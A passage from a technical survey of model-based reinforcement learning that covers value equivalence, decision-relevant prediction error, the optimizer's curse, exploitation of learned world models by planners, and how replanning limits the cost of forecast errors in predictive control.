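As in the example of the television static, a model can misdescribe much of the environment and still rank the actions correctly. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a precise condition under which a model's errors make no difference to planning. Their definition uses the Bellman update, which estimates a state's value as the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state:

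T_π v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)].

Here π is the policy, the function v assigns a value to each state, and s′ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

For example, a robot may leave a room through either of two corridors that are equally far from its charger. A model that always confuses the corridors predicts the wrong one every time, but the value updates based on its predictions are still correct because both corridors have the same value. If someone moves the charger into one corridor, the same model can lead the robot to choose the other.

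The more policies and value functions a model must give correct updates for, the fewer value-equivalent models exist. In an environment with 10 states, two actions and known rewards, the transition probabilities contain 180 free numbers. If a model must give correct updates for the two policies that always choose the same action, and for three independent value functions, at most 140 of these numbers remain free. With ten independent value functions, none remain free, and only the true model is value-equivalent.

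Grimm and colleagues also prove that ordinary training, which fits the observed transitions as closely as possible, can miss a value-equivalent model. Such training spreads a model's limited capacity over everything that happens. The researchers collected data with random actions and trained models of limited capacity either to fit the transitions or to be value-equivalent. They then learned a policy from each model and ran it in the real environment. The value-equivalent models led to better policies in two small grid tasks and in balancing a pole on a cart. In the tests that varied capacity, the advantage was greatest where capacity was lowest.

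They interpret MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, as applying the same principle. But a model that is equivalent for some policies may not be equivalent for others. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by He and colleagues, who found that MuZero's model was accurate on trajectories from its training but generalised poorly to unfamiliar policies.

An agent also doesn't need a value-equivalent model to choose well. For example, a model that overestimates every reward by the same amount is not value equivalent to the real environment, but in a task that never ends it leads to the same decisions as the correct rewards would.

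### Moving noise between parts of the state

Wang and colleagues built a task in which they knew exactly which parts of the state affect the best action. On an 8×8 grid, a wall with one door separates the agent from its goal. The agent must fetch a key, open the door and reach the goal within 60 steps, and the best route takes 11 to 13.

Twelve numbers describe the state. Six of them matter to the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six, which have no effect on the task, are a colour that stays fixed throughout an episode, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two moving objects.

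The study evaluated 55 models. For 48 of them, the researchers took the true rules of the grid and added random noise to each predicted state, with separate noise levels for the relevant and irrelevant numbers. Each noisy prediction became the input for the next prediction. With these models, the planner examined all 256 sequences of four moves, scored the final states with the exact table of values and replanned after every move. The other seven models were neural networks trained on recorded moves.

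Decision-relevant prediction error is the average squared error over a rollout of H = 10 steps, with a weight for each number in the state:

(1/H) Σ_t Σ_j w_j (ŝ_tj − s_tj)².

Here ŝ_tj is the predicted value of number j at step t, s_tj is its real value, and w_j reflects how much changing that number alters the value of the state. The irrelevant numbers have a weight of zero. Total error weights all twelve numbers equally.

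Across the 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error, where −1 would mean that success always falls as error rises. Among the 48 noise models, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98. Of the two models with total errors within 1% of each other, one had noise only on the irrelevant numbers and succeeded in 97% of episodes, while the other had most of its noise on the relevant numbers and succeeded in 37%.

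The planner rounds each predicted coordinate to the nearest cell before looking up its value, so rounding removes any error of less than half a cell. The last column of the table lists estimates of how often the error exceeds half a cell after four steps, calculated with the square-root rule for independent noise.

| Relevant noise per step (cells) | Success | Estimated chance that a coordinate rounds to the wrong cell |
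|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 97% | 1% |
| 0.15 | 93% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 85% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 32% |
| 0.30 | 46% | 40% |
| 0.35 | 37% | 48% |

The success rate stays flat while rounding removes almost all the noise, then falls quickly once more noise gets through. Irrelevant noise changed none of these success rates, although it raised total error in the top row from 0.020 to 1.864.

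Part of this result follows from the design. The planner never reads the irrelevant numbers, so errors in them cannot affect its choice, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Irrelevant noise could harm a planner whose value estimate depended on the colour of the background. The experiment does show that total error, a standard measure for comparing models, can rank them badly for planning.

Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version of the task, the colour determined which of two goals was safe, and reaching the unsafe goal ended the episode with a penalty. One model had noise on the colour, and another had equally strong noise on the flipping bit. Both succeeded in 97% of episodes in the original task. In the second version, the model with the noisy bit stayed at 97%, but the model with the noisy colour fell to 82%, even though its total error was lower.

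### Searching deeper with the same model

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of planning further ahead by keeping the model fixed and searching to depths of 1, 2 and 4. Relevant noise did more harm the deeper the planner searched, though small amounts of it were harmless at shallow depths. Irrelevant noise did no harm at any depth.

Accumulated error explains at least part of this. With relevant noise of 0.35 cells per step, the chance that a coordinate rounds to the wrong cell is about 15% after one step, 31% after two and 48% after four. A deeper search also compares more sequences, 256 instead of 4, which gives the planner more chances to choose one that looks good only because of noise. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

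It also does not show that shallow planning is better in general. The planner scored final states with exact values, so with an accurate model, looking one step ahead was enough to find the best move. Searching deeper could add errors but no new information. An agent with a poor value estimate might gain more from the extra steps than it loses to the added errors.

### Rare events and unknown relevance

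The seven neural networks did not follow the pattern of the noise models. Total error and decision-relevant error each had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so networks with larger errors tended to do slightly better. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but neither measure was useful for identifying the good ones. The network with the highest decision-relevant error succeeded in 70% of episodes, while the one with the lowest succeeded in only 4%. The network that succeeded in 4% had been trained without regard to the irrelevant numbers, and its rollouts drifted into states unlike any in its training data.

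An additional network had small average errors, but the agent using it never reached the goal. The network learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. At the moment of pickup, it predicted a value of 0.19 for carrying the key, and the planner needed at least 0.5 to expect the door to open. The planner therefore expected every plan through the door to fail. Giving more weight to key and door events in training cut the error on those events to a third. Success was 79%, compared with 75% for ordinary training, a difference well within the uncertainty of the two figures.

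Measuring decision-relevant error also requires knowing which numbers are relevant. When Wang and colleagues estimated the weights from data, about 40% of the total weight went to irrelevant numbers, and the measure predicted success no better than total error did. Even when the relevant numbers were otherwise correctly identified, counting the irrelevant colour as relevant weakened the measure's correlation with success from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant numbers did no harm, but only because the noise models had equally strong noise on all six. The study covers a single small grid, so it does not show whether the measure would work for models that predict camera images.

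### Near and far goals in TwoRoom

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* found that the same errors can have different consequences at different distances. It reproduced LeWorldModel, a learned image model, on TwoRoom, a simulation in which a point must move through two rooms joined by a door. As with RoboJEPA, the planner compares predicted image features with those of a goal image. It looks 25 environment steps ahead.

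The success rates given earlier for three saved versions of the model were for goals 100 steps away, with a limit of 50 steps. The study also tested goals 25 steps away, and it tested the 100-step goals with a limit of 150 steps. Each test had 50 episodes. As before, one-step error is measured relative to the error from assuming that nothing moves.

| Saved version | One-step error | Past images in input | Near goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 150 steps allowed |
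|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reproduction | 0.829 | 1 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original developers' release | 0.410 | 3 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected reproduction | 0.116 | 3 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

On near goals, the versions that predicted more accurately succeeded more often, but with 50 episodes the differences could be due to chance. On far goals, the least accurate version was clearly the most successful, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With a limit of 50 steps, the two more accurate versions ended up farther from the goal on average than random actions did. Tripling the limit raised the success rate of the least accurate version by 26 percentage points, but by only 2 and 6 points for the others, which were mostly moving in the wrong direction.

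These results do not establish that accuracy itself causes poor planning over long distances. The study compared only three saved versions, each from a single training run. The two that failed on far goals received three past images as input, while the successful one received only one. This difference in context length, rather than accuracy, could explain the reversal.

### When the objective stops measuring distance

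In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, a follow-up to their own reproduction, Singh (2026) blames the planner's objective instead. Singh first measured how accurate the corrected reproduction's rollouts were. Their error, again divided by the error from assuming that nothing moves, was 0.066 after 5 environment steps, 0.090 after 25 and 0.189 after 75. The planner looks only 25 steps ahead, and the rollouts were still fairly accurate over that range. This ratio can understate how fast the rollout error grows, because the error from assuming no movement also grows over time. Singh measured the ratio on only one version.

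The planner's score was much less reliable. Singh compared the distances between real positions in the two rooms with the distances between their features, a test that involves no prediction error. The average feature distance rose from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to 20.0 at 60 to 80 units, then hardly changed, and fell slightly beyond 120 units. Far from the goal, even a planner that predicted features perfectly would therefore give nearly the same score to moving toward the goal and moving away from it, and could rank the wrong move higher.

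The features did contain the necessary information, since a linear formula could recover the agent's position from them almost exactly. Singh kept the same model and replaced the score with either the distance between recovered positions or a learned estimate of how many steps separate two images.

| Score for comparing plans | Corrected reproduction | Original developers' release |
|---|---|---|
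| Distance between features | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between recovered positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned estimate of steps | 98% | 34% |

(Far goals reached within 150 steps.)

In the corrected reproduction, the learned estimate did best even though it measured straight-line distance less accurately than the recovered positions did. It assigned about 24% more distance to pairs of positions on opposite sides of the wall than to pairs in the same room with the same straight-line distance. The agent has to go through the door to reach the other room, so the relevant distance is the number of steps.

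Singh also compared the original score across four saved versions. The better a version's feature distances ranked real distances, the more far goals it reached, with success rates of 80%, 66%, 26% and 14%. Singh says that versions with more accurate predictions had less long-horizon success, but the reported figures do not fully support this. The version with an error of 0.116 reached more far goals than the one with 0.410, and Singh reports no one-step error for the fourth version.

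The reproduction lists that fourth version with three past images as input, but the follow-up lists it with one. If three is correct, context length alone cannot explain the failures, since this version still reached 66% of far goals. Other training settings also differed, so neither paper identifies why some versions had better feature distances.

Prediction error still mattered after Singh replaced the score. The learned estimate of steps was trained on real images, but planning applied it to predicted features. This switch increased the estimate's error by only 3% with the corrected reproduction, but by 74% with the less accurate original release. Training the estimate on predicted features as well reduced the 74% increase to 11%, and the 34% in the table is the result after this extra training. The same model's errors affected the simpler position score much less.

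## How searching for the best plan favours overrated plans

A planner that compares more plans has more chances to find one whose score is too high. This may partly explain why noise did more harm in deeper searches in Wang and colleagues' grid experiment.

### The optimizer's curse

A planner's estimate of a plan's return is the true return plus an error. The plan with the highest estimate ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its error happens to be high. Its estimate is therefore too high on average, even if the errors for each plan average zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that decision-makers who take such estimates at face value should expect disappointment.

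The effect is easiest to calculate when all plans are equally good, because then the errors alone determine which plan wins. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate is too high, on average, by the expected maximum of n draws from that distribution, where n is the number of plans. With four possible moves per step, as in the grid task, there are 4 plans at depth 1, 16 at depth 2 and 256 at depth 4, which gives average overestimates of about 1.03, 1.77 and 2.8, respectively.

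This overrating grows slowly with the number of plans, n, and never exceeds √(2 ln n). For the 4^H sequences of length H, that limit is about 1.67√H. At depth 10, the planner would compare about a million sequences, and the estimate for the winning sequence would be too high by about 4.9. However, deeper plans usually have larger errors. If each step adds an independent error of the same size, the standard deviation of the total also grows with √H, so the limit on overrating grows in proportion to H.

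Real plans overlap, which reduces the effect. Two sequences with the same first three moves pass through the same first three predicted states, so they share the errors of those steps, and shared errors cannot put one sequence ahead of the other. If the four steps contribute equal, independent errors and the total for each sequence still has a standard deviation of 1, the winner among 256 sequences is overrated by about 2.5 instead of 2.8. If instead half the error variance is common to all the plans, the figure is 2.0.

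### When overrating costs return

Overrating a plan, like any other prediction error, causes decision loss only if it leads the planner to choose a worse plan over a better one. If all the plans are equally good, the planner loses nothing by picking an overrated one.

In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three alternatives whose true values are a fixed gap apart, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The last column of the table adds the average decision loss, calculated from the same assumptions.

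| Gap between true values | Winner's average overrating | Chance of choosing the best | Average decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

Overrating falls steadily as the gap widens. The average loss first rises and then falls, because a wider gap, like a larger action margin, makes mistakes less frequent but makes each one worse. It is largest when the gap is about as large as the errors.

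An agent can also remove the overrating without choosing a better plan. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards what the decision-maker expected before the analysis. If true values and errors both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the adjustment halves every estimate. The chosen plan's estimate is then right on average, but the plans keep the same ranking.

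The adjustment changes the choice only when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the estimate for plan A is 3, with an error standard deviation of 2, and the estimate for plan B is 2, with an error standard deviation of 0.5. With the same prior expectations, the adjusted estimates are 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B, so the agent switches to B. Estimates from learned models are often unequally reliable, because some plans stay close to the training data while others lead to situations outside it.

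### Horizon, width and strength of search

In an exhaustive search, the depth determines both the length and the number of plans. Most planners set the two separately. For example, a planner can compare 500 or 50,000 random sequences, each either 5 or 20 steps long.

Planning further ahead adds more predictions, and so more error, to each plan's score. Comparing more plans at a fixed horizon does not change the typical error in each score, but it gives the planner more chances to find an overrated plan. The optimizer's curse describes this second case most directly.

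A stronger optimiser repeatedly adjusts the actions in a candidate plan in whichever direction raises the predicted return. It can reach actions that random sampling would almost never produce and for which the model is badly wrong. The calculation with independent errors no longer applies, because the optimiser is moving towards large errors instead of drawing them by chance.

### Model exploitation as a reversed ranking

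Researchers have used the term model exploitation loosely for policies that do well in a learned model and badly in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives it an exact definition that does not depend on how the planner searches. Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π and Ĵ(π) its value in the world model. For a given task and set of policies, the model is exploitable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

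J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

A single pair in the wrong order is enough to meet the definition. The definition is based on an earlier one for reward hacking, in which the error is in the reward function instead of the world model.

The paper proves that exploitation is nearly unavoidable when a policy's action probabilities can vary freely. Exploitation is ruled out only if the model ranks all policies in their true order, or if all policies have the same value, either in the model or in reality.

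The proof uses small changes to a policy. Suppose a policy takes a certain action with probability p in one state and q in another. Near the current policy, the true value varies as 2p + q, and the model's value varies as 2p + 0.9q. If the agent raises p by 0.10 and lowers q by 0.21, the true value falls by 0.01 while the model's value rises by 0.011. A change like this exists at any policy where the two values increase fastest in different directions. If the directions match at every policy, the two values must rank policies identically.

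The result about reversals still holds if the agent can choose only from policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best, or only from policies that are almost deterministic.

It does not cover a planner that compares a fixed list of action sequences, such as the 256 in the grid task, because one sequence in such a list cannot be changed gradually into another. A model can rank a finite list correctly, and is certain to if the true values all differ by more than twice the largest value error. The paper does not establish when exploitation can be avoided for finite sets in general.

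### The safe horizon

The reversal in the example above makes a difference of only 0.01. To exclude such small reversals, the paper introduces a tolerance, written here as κ. A model is κ-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better by more than κ in reality and the other is better by more than κ in the model.

This relaxed definition allows a guarantee when there are finitely many states and actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's rewards are exact. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on wrong next states, which is half the transition error ε_T, and let h = 1/(1−γ) be the effective horizon.

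If a model is κ-exploitable, its value errors for the two policies add up to more than 2κ, so at least one of them exceeds κ. The tight simulation lemma limits every value error to δh(h−1)/(1 + δ(h−1)). As long as this limit is at most κ, no such pair can exist. Setting the limit equal to κ and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

h_safe = [1 + κ + √((1−κ)² + 4κ/δ)] / 2.

With the transition error of 0.1 used earlier (δ = 0.05) and a tolerance of 1, the most reward that a single step can bring, the safe horizon is 5.5 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.82. A model ten times as accurate has a safe horizon of 15.1 steps. The paper also gives a simpler and slightly stricter rule, h < √(κ/δ), under which planning ten times as far ahead requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

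Any longer horizon is unsafe for some model with the same δ. The paper proves this with an example much like the following. A machine earns 1 per step while it runs. One action keeps it running and the other has a 5% chance of breaking it permanently, but the model swaps the two actions' effects. With γ = 0.9, always taking the safe action is worth 10 and always taking the harmful one is worth 6.9. A planner that relies on the model takes the harmful action every time and so loses 3.1.

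Even within the safe horizon, the decision loss can reach 2κ, which matches the earlier limit of twice the value error. Suppose κ is 1 and the model rates the worse of two policies 0.1 higher than the better one, although its true value is 1.9 lower. The theorem permits this because the 0.1 margin is smaller than the tolerance, but the agent loses 1.9 by choosing the worse policy.

### Reversals that the planner never meets

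The theorem covers every set of policies, so it applies even to an optimiser that always finds the best policy according to the model. But a real agent may be unaffected when the model ranks two policies in the wrong order, because both may be too poor for the planner to choose, or they may be almost equally good.

The paper's examples lend some support to this objection. They use a task with three states, two actions and γ = 0.9. A computer search for exploitable models produced two very inaccurate ones, with δ at 0.81 and 0.64. Their largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, although the theorem allowed up to 8.79 and 8.52. A third model, with δ at 0.14, ranked every policy in the comparison correctly, although the theorem allowed a reversal of 5.58. The comparison included only policies that use the same action probabilities in every state, so a larger set might contain worse reversals. The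 paper accepts that small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a safety problem.

However, a planner picks policies from the top of the model's ranking rather than at random, and overrated policies are concentrated there. When the model ranks these policies in the wrong order, the loss in performance depends on the task and the search method, and researchers have begun to measure it.

### Optimism in a navigation task

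In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) compared several planners that used the same world models, learned entirely from recorded data. In the tests, a simulated robot drove to one goal after another, and the episode ended if it entered a hazard.

Two of the planners, CEM and MPPI, search by repeated random sampling, much as RoboJEPA does. The third, successive convex programming (SCP), uses the model's gradients, which describe how the predicted return changes with each action. It makes a linear approximation of the model near the current plan, solves the resulting easier problem and repeats. Younger started SCP either from its own previous plan or from the better of that plan and one found by a short round of sampling.

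If SCP exploited the models more than sampling did, its plans' actual returns should have fallen further short of their predicted returns. Younger measured this shortfall as "optimism", the predicted return of each executed plan minus the return the robot received from that step on.

| Planning horizon | Average optimism, lowest to highest planner |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 steps | 2.20 to 2.44 |
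| 30 steps | 2.41 to 2.56 |

The planners were almost equally optimistic. SCP with a sampled start was within the range of the sampling methods at 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 above it at 30, a difference that chance could explain. Younger found no evidence that this version exploited the models more than sampling did. SCP without a sampled start was the most optimistic planner at 20 and 30 steps. The robot has only two controls, so these results are weak evidence about robots with many joints, where an optimiser has many more ways to find errors.

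Much of this optimism probably comes from the planners' value estimate rather than the search. Younger deliberately trained that estimate towards the better outcomes in the data, which raises the predicted return of every plan. The increase in optimism at longer horizons is also hard to interpret, because each horizon had its own world model.

Optimism predicted real performance poorly. Every planner had fewer accidents at the longer horizons, where optimism was higher. At 10 steps, SCP without a sampled start was the least optimistic planner and the least safe. In the main comparison, it entered a hazard in 58% of episodes, compared with 21% for SCP with a sampled start.

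Younger also widened the search, letting the sampling methods draw 65,536 sequences per round instead of 512 so that they had as much computing time as SCP. If the plans were equally good and their errors independent, this would raise the winner's overrating from about 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations. Yet the real return rose in three of four comparisons. On the easier task, MPPI's return rose from 0.87 to 1.15, while CEM's fell from 0.98 to 0.94. Both methods improved on the harder task. The extra sequences evidently contained enough good plans to make up for any additional overrating.

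### Judging plans and generating them

Stronger optimisation had a clearer effect in *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which studied a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk through a maze to the place shown in a goal image. The paper builds on an existing planner, H-JEPA, whose world model works on three time scales. The upper levels choose intermediate goals, and the lowest level chooses the movements. At each level, H-JEPA starts from random plans and improves them with up to 90 gradient steps.

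Liu and colleagues saved the simulator's full state at 720 moments, let H-JEPA plan from each one, and executed the plans after different numbers of gradient steps. They measured how far the robot ended up from its intermediate goal, as a squared distance between image features. This real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 during the first 10 steps, and was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between the predicted and real errors nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Most of the optimisation therefore reduced only the predicted error.

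The researchers explain this by splitting the predicted error into the real error minus the model's optimism, which is the amount by which it underestimates the error. An optimiser can lower the predicted error by lowering the real error or by raising the optimism, and a gradient step combines the two in whatever way lowers the predicted error fastest. Once the easy real improvements are gone, rising optimism can account for nearly all of the further drop in predicted error.

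Prediction errors do less harm to a planner that only compares finished plans, because overestimating every plan by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged. If the model overestimates each plan's value by between 9 and 11, the chosen plan can be worse than the best available one by at most 2. This limit depends on the spread of the errors across the candidate plans, which can be much smaller than the errors themselves.

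To test how well the model judges plans, Liu and colleagues executed eight candidates from each of three sources at 300 saved states. The sources were H-JEPA's own optimised plans, action sequences recorded in similar states, and a separate network, trained on recorded data, that proposes action sequences for a given state and goal. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's ranking of the candidates and their actual ranking when executed.

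| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation | Model picks the best plan | Average optimism | Real error of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA's optimised plans | −0.03 | 12.0% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Proposals for the goal | 0.28 | 22.0% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

Random choice would pick the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time, so the model's ranking of the optimised plans was no better than chance. This may be because the optimiser had already pushed all eight to very low predicted errors, so the remaining differences between the predictions were mostly noise.

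The optimised plans were still nearly as good as the proposals, with actual errors of 24.3 and 23.0, even though the model overestimated the optimised plans by about fourteen times as much. The model ranked the recorded actions most accurately, but they led to the worst results because they were not aimed at the current goal. A planner needs good plans among its candidates as well as a model that ranks them accurately.

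Liu and colleagues built a planner, CriticJEPA, that takes its candidates from the proposal network and uses the unchanged world model to choose among them. It reached the goal in 78.7% of episodes, compared with 67.6% for H-JEPA, and used about one-eightieth of the computation. Executing a single proposal without comparing it to others succeeded in only 44.7%, so choosing with the world model contributed a great deal. In two other tasks, however, a single proposal succeeded every time. Part of CriticJEPA's advantage therefore comes from what the proposal network learned, and not only from less exploitation of the world model's errors.

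Considering more candidate plans helped when the model could distinguish between them. CriticJEPA's success rate was 68.7% with 8 to 16 proposals per level, ten points lower than with 100 to 200. But H-JEPA's success rate on one world model fell from 72% to 70% when the researchers gave it five times as many starting plans at the lowest level.

A little optimisation also helped. The researchers adjusted every proposal with a few gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original, before using the model to choose one. In a test on one world model with a fixed number of candidates, two steps raised the success rate from 84.0% to 94.7%. With twenty steps it was 90.7%, still higher than with none, and the drop from 94.7% is small enough to be chance.

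## How replanning reduces the effect of distant forecast errors

A planner that has chosen an overrated plan can stop after the first step and replan. If it does this at every step, each new plan starts from the real state instead of a predicted one, so errors in the old rollout do not carry over into the new plan.

Replanning also limits the harm from bad forecasts, because the planner chooses its later actions using newer forecasts. A forecast about a distant step can therefore affect the outcome only through the present action. In many control problems, distant forecasts barely change the present action, so errors in them do little harm.

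### Forecast weights in a simple controller

Suppose a controller tries to keep the water in a tank at a target level. Let x be the deviation from the target, u the amount that the controller pumps in or out, and w the disturbance, which is the net amount that rain and consumption add. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Each step adds a penalty of q·x² + u², where q is the weight on deviations relative to pumping. The controller has this exact equation and measures x without error, but it has only forecasts of w.

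Without disturbances, the lowest total cost from a state x has the form P·x². The controller pays q·x² for the present deviation and chooses u to minimise u² + P(x + u)². The best choice is u = −P/(1+P)·x, which makes that second part P/(1+P)·x². So P must satisfy

P = q + P/(1+P),

which gives P = 1.618 for q = 1 and P = 0.105 for q = 0.01.

Future disturbances add a term proportional to x, so the lowest cost becomes P·x² + 2s(t)·x plus a constant. The controller now minimises u² + P(x + u + w)² + 2s(t+1)·(x + u + w), and the best action is

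u(t) = −[P(x(t) + w(t)) + s(t+1)] / (1+P).

Putting this action back into the cost gives s(t) = [P·w(t) + s(t+1)] / (1+P). Each step back in time therefore divides a disturbance's effect by 1+P. Writing out all the terms gives

u(t) = −P/(1+P) × [x(t) + w(t) + w(t+1)/(1+P) + w(t+2)/(1+P)² + …].

A planner uses its forecasts in place of the true values of w. If it looks H steps ahead and scores the final state with P·x², the sum includes only the first H forecasts, and their weights don't change.

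| Steps ahead | Weight of the forecast, q = 1 | Weight of the forecast, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.00004 | 0.035 |

With q = 1, each weight is 0.382 times the one before. With q = 0.01, the ratio is 0.905, and a forecast for ten steps ahead has more than a third of the weight of the forecast for the current step.

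The difference comes from how quickly the controller corrects deviations. With q = 1, a deviation is penalized as heavily as a pumping action of the same size, so the controller removes 62% of any deviation at once. It can correct most of a disturbance when it arrives, so preparing in advance helps little. With q = 0.01, pumping is penalized much more heavily than deviation. The total penalty is then lowest when the controller spreads its response over many small actions, and those it takes before the disturbance arrives depend on distant forecasts.

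In both cases, the weights of all future forecasts add up to 1. If every forecast is too high by 1, the action is too low by 1 for any value of q, so the fading weights do not reduce the effect of a persistent bias.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Zhang, Li and Li (2021), in *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions*, prove a formula for the loss in systems of this kind. At each step, they compare the controller's action with the best action from the same state. The total loss is the sum of the squared differences, each multiplied by a factor that is 1+P for the tank. A single error of size e in a forecast k steps ahead therefore costs

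q·e² / (1+P)^(2k).

With q = 1 and an error of 1, the cost is 1 for an error in the current step, 0.146 for one step ahead, 0.021 for two and 0.003 for three. With q = 0.01, the cost is only 0.01 for the current step, but it is still 0.0055 for three steps ahead.

If a forecaster wrongly predicts a disturbance of 1 three steps from now and withdraws the prediction at the next step, the loss is 0.003 with q = 1. If the forecaster instead repeats the prediction until the disturbance fails to arrive, the loss is 0.003 + 0.021 + 0.146 + 1 = 1.17, and the last forecast causes 85% of it. An early false alarm therefore adds little loss as long as the forecast improves before the disturbance is due.

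Open-loop execution, in which the agent carries out its original plan without replanning, removes this protection. Suppose the tank is at its target and the forecast inflow for the current step is 1, but nothing flows in, then or later. The controller pumps out 0.62 because of the forecast. If it replans, it measures that the level is too low and pumps water back in. If it follows its original plan, it keeps pumping water out and the level falls further below the target.

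| After step | Deviation with replanning | Deviation without replanning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| 2 | −0.24 | −0.85 |
| 3 | −0.09 | −0.94 |
| 4 | −0.03 | −0.98 |

The false forecast adds 1.0 to the total loss with replanning, but without it the added loss is 9.4 after ten steps and grows by about 1 with every further step. A controller that carries out its whole plan ends up about 1 below the target, whichever step the false forecast was for, because its actions together remove the full unit. The weights in the earlier table apply only to the first action, so only a controller that replans benefits from them.

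### Bounds for larger systems

Control theorists often measure a controller's performance by its regret, which is its total cost minus the lowest cost possible with perfect knowledge of the future. Regret thus includes both truncation loss and decision loss.

Zhang and colleagues bound the regret of model predictive control in linear systems with many state variables and quadratic costs that change over time. The first part of their bound corresponds to truncation loss and shrinks exponentially as the controller receives forecasts for more steps. The second part corresponds to decision loss and sums the squared forecast errors, weighting errors k steps ahead by ρ^k, where ρ is a number below 1. A longer horizon reduces the first part but adds more errors to the second.

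The bound overestimates the loss from distant errors. For the tank with q = 1, ρ is 0.618, so the bound on the loss from a given error falls by 38% for each step further ahead the error lies, while the exact loss falls by 85%.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the controller has an exact model of the dynamics and upcoming costs, that it can stabilise the system, and that every deviation and every action is penalised. They also choose the cost of the final state so that the controller remains stable. If some deviation were not penalised, ρ would be 1 and the bound would no longer shrink with distance. If part of the system drifted away and no action could influence it, observing the drift would not help.

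Lin, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems*, study systems whose dynamics can change over time and whose costs need not be quadratic. They prove that if the disturbance at one step changes, the optimal state h steps away changes by at most a constant times λ^h, with λ below 1. The optimisation problem that defines the best plan directly links each state only to the states just before and after it, so a change at one step reaches a distant state only through the steps in between, and it weakens along the way.

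If the controller can reach any state in a single step, their formula is

λ = 1 − 2 / (1 + √(1 + 2ℓ/μ)).

Here μ is the smallest curvature of the penalty for being off target, and ℓ is the largest curvature of the penalty for moving between states. For the tank, the formula gives 0.45 with q = 1 and 0.92 with q = 0.01, slightly above the exact ratios of 0.38 and 0.90. As in the tank, distant disturbances matter more when the penalty for acting is large and the penalty for being off target is small.

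The proof requires that the controller can reach any state from any other within a fixed number of steps. The more steps this takes, the closer λ can be to 1. Without this condition, the proof fails because the controller may be unable to undo the effect of a disturbance. Lin and colleagues' regret bounds assume exact forecasts, so they cover only truncation loss.

### When the forecasts of a larger system are wrong

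A year later, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*, added forecast errors. Let E be the sum of all squared forecast errors over a run of T steps, with each error k steps ahead multiplied by λ^k. With a horizon of H steps, the regret is at most a constant times

√(T·E + λ^(2H)·T²) + E.

For small errors, the square root dominates, so halving the errors only halves the bound, whereas in the tank it would quarter the actual loss. The general result covers many more systems but gives a weaker guarantee.

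The proof uses the fact that slightly wrong forecasts lead to slightly wrong actions when the state is close to the best possible trajectory, and that the state stays close to that trajectory if all actions so far were only slightly wrong. The influence of distant errors must fade fast enough for its total to stay finite, but it does not have to fade exponentially.

How large the errors can be before the bound fails depends on what the controller is wrong about. In a linear system without constraints, the bound holds for errors of any size if only the disturbance forecasts are wrong and the horizon is long enough. Such errors shift the action but do not change how the controller responds to the state it observes. In the tank, the controller removes 62% of an observed deviation regardless of the forecast.

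Errors in the dynamics or the costs do change this response. Suppose the tank's pump is four times as strong as in the controller's model. With q = 1, the controller measures a deviation of 1 and computes a correction of 0.62, but the pump removes 2.47. The deviation becomes −1.47, then 2.17, and the swings keep growing even though the controller measures the true level and replans at every step.

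For this reason, Lin and colleagues require the total of these errors, counting distant steps less, to always stay below a limit. They also require that the controller be able to reach any state under both the predicted and real dynamics, because otherwise it may plan arbitrarily large actions.

Nonlinear or constrained systems need stricter conditions. The influence of distant errors is certain to fade only near the best trajectory, so the errors must be small enough to keep the system there. The planner must also aim for a final state close to the one on the best trajectory, which is generally unknown. Even then, the result bounds only the cost and does not guarantee that the planner can always find a plan that respects the constraints.

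### Errors in disturbances and errors in everything

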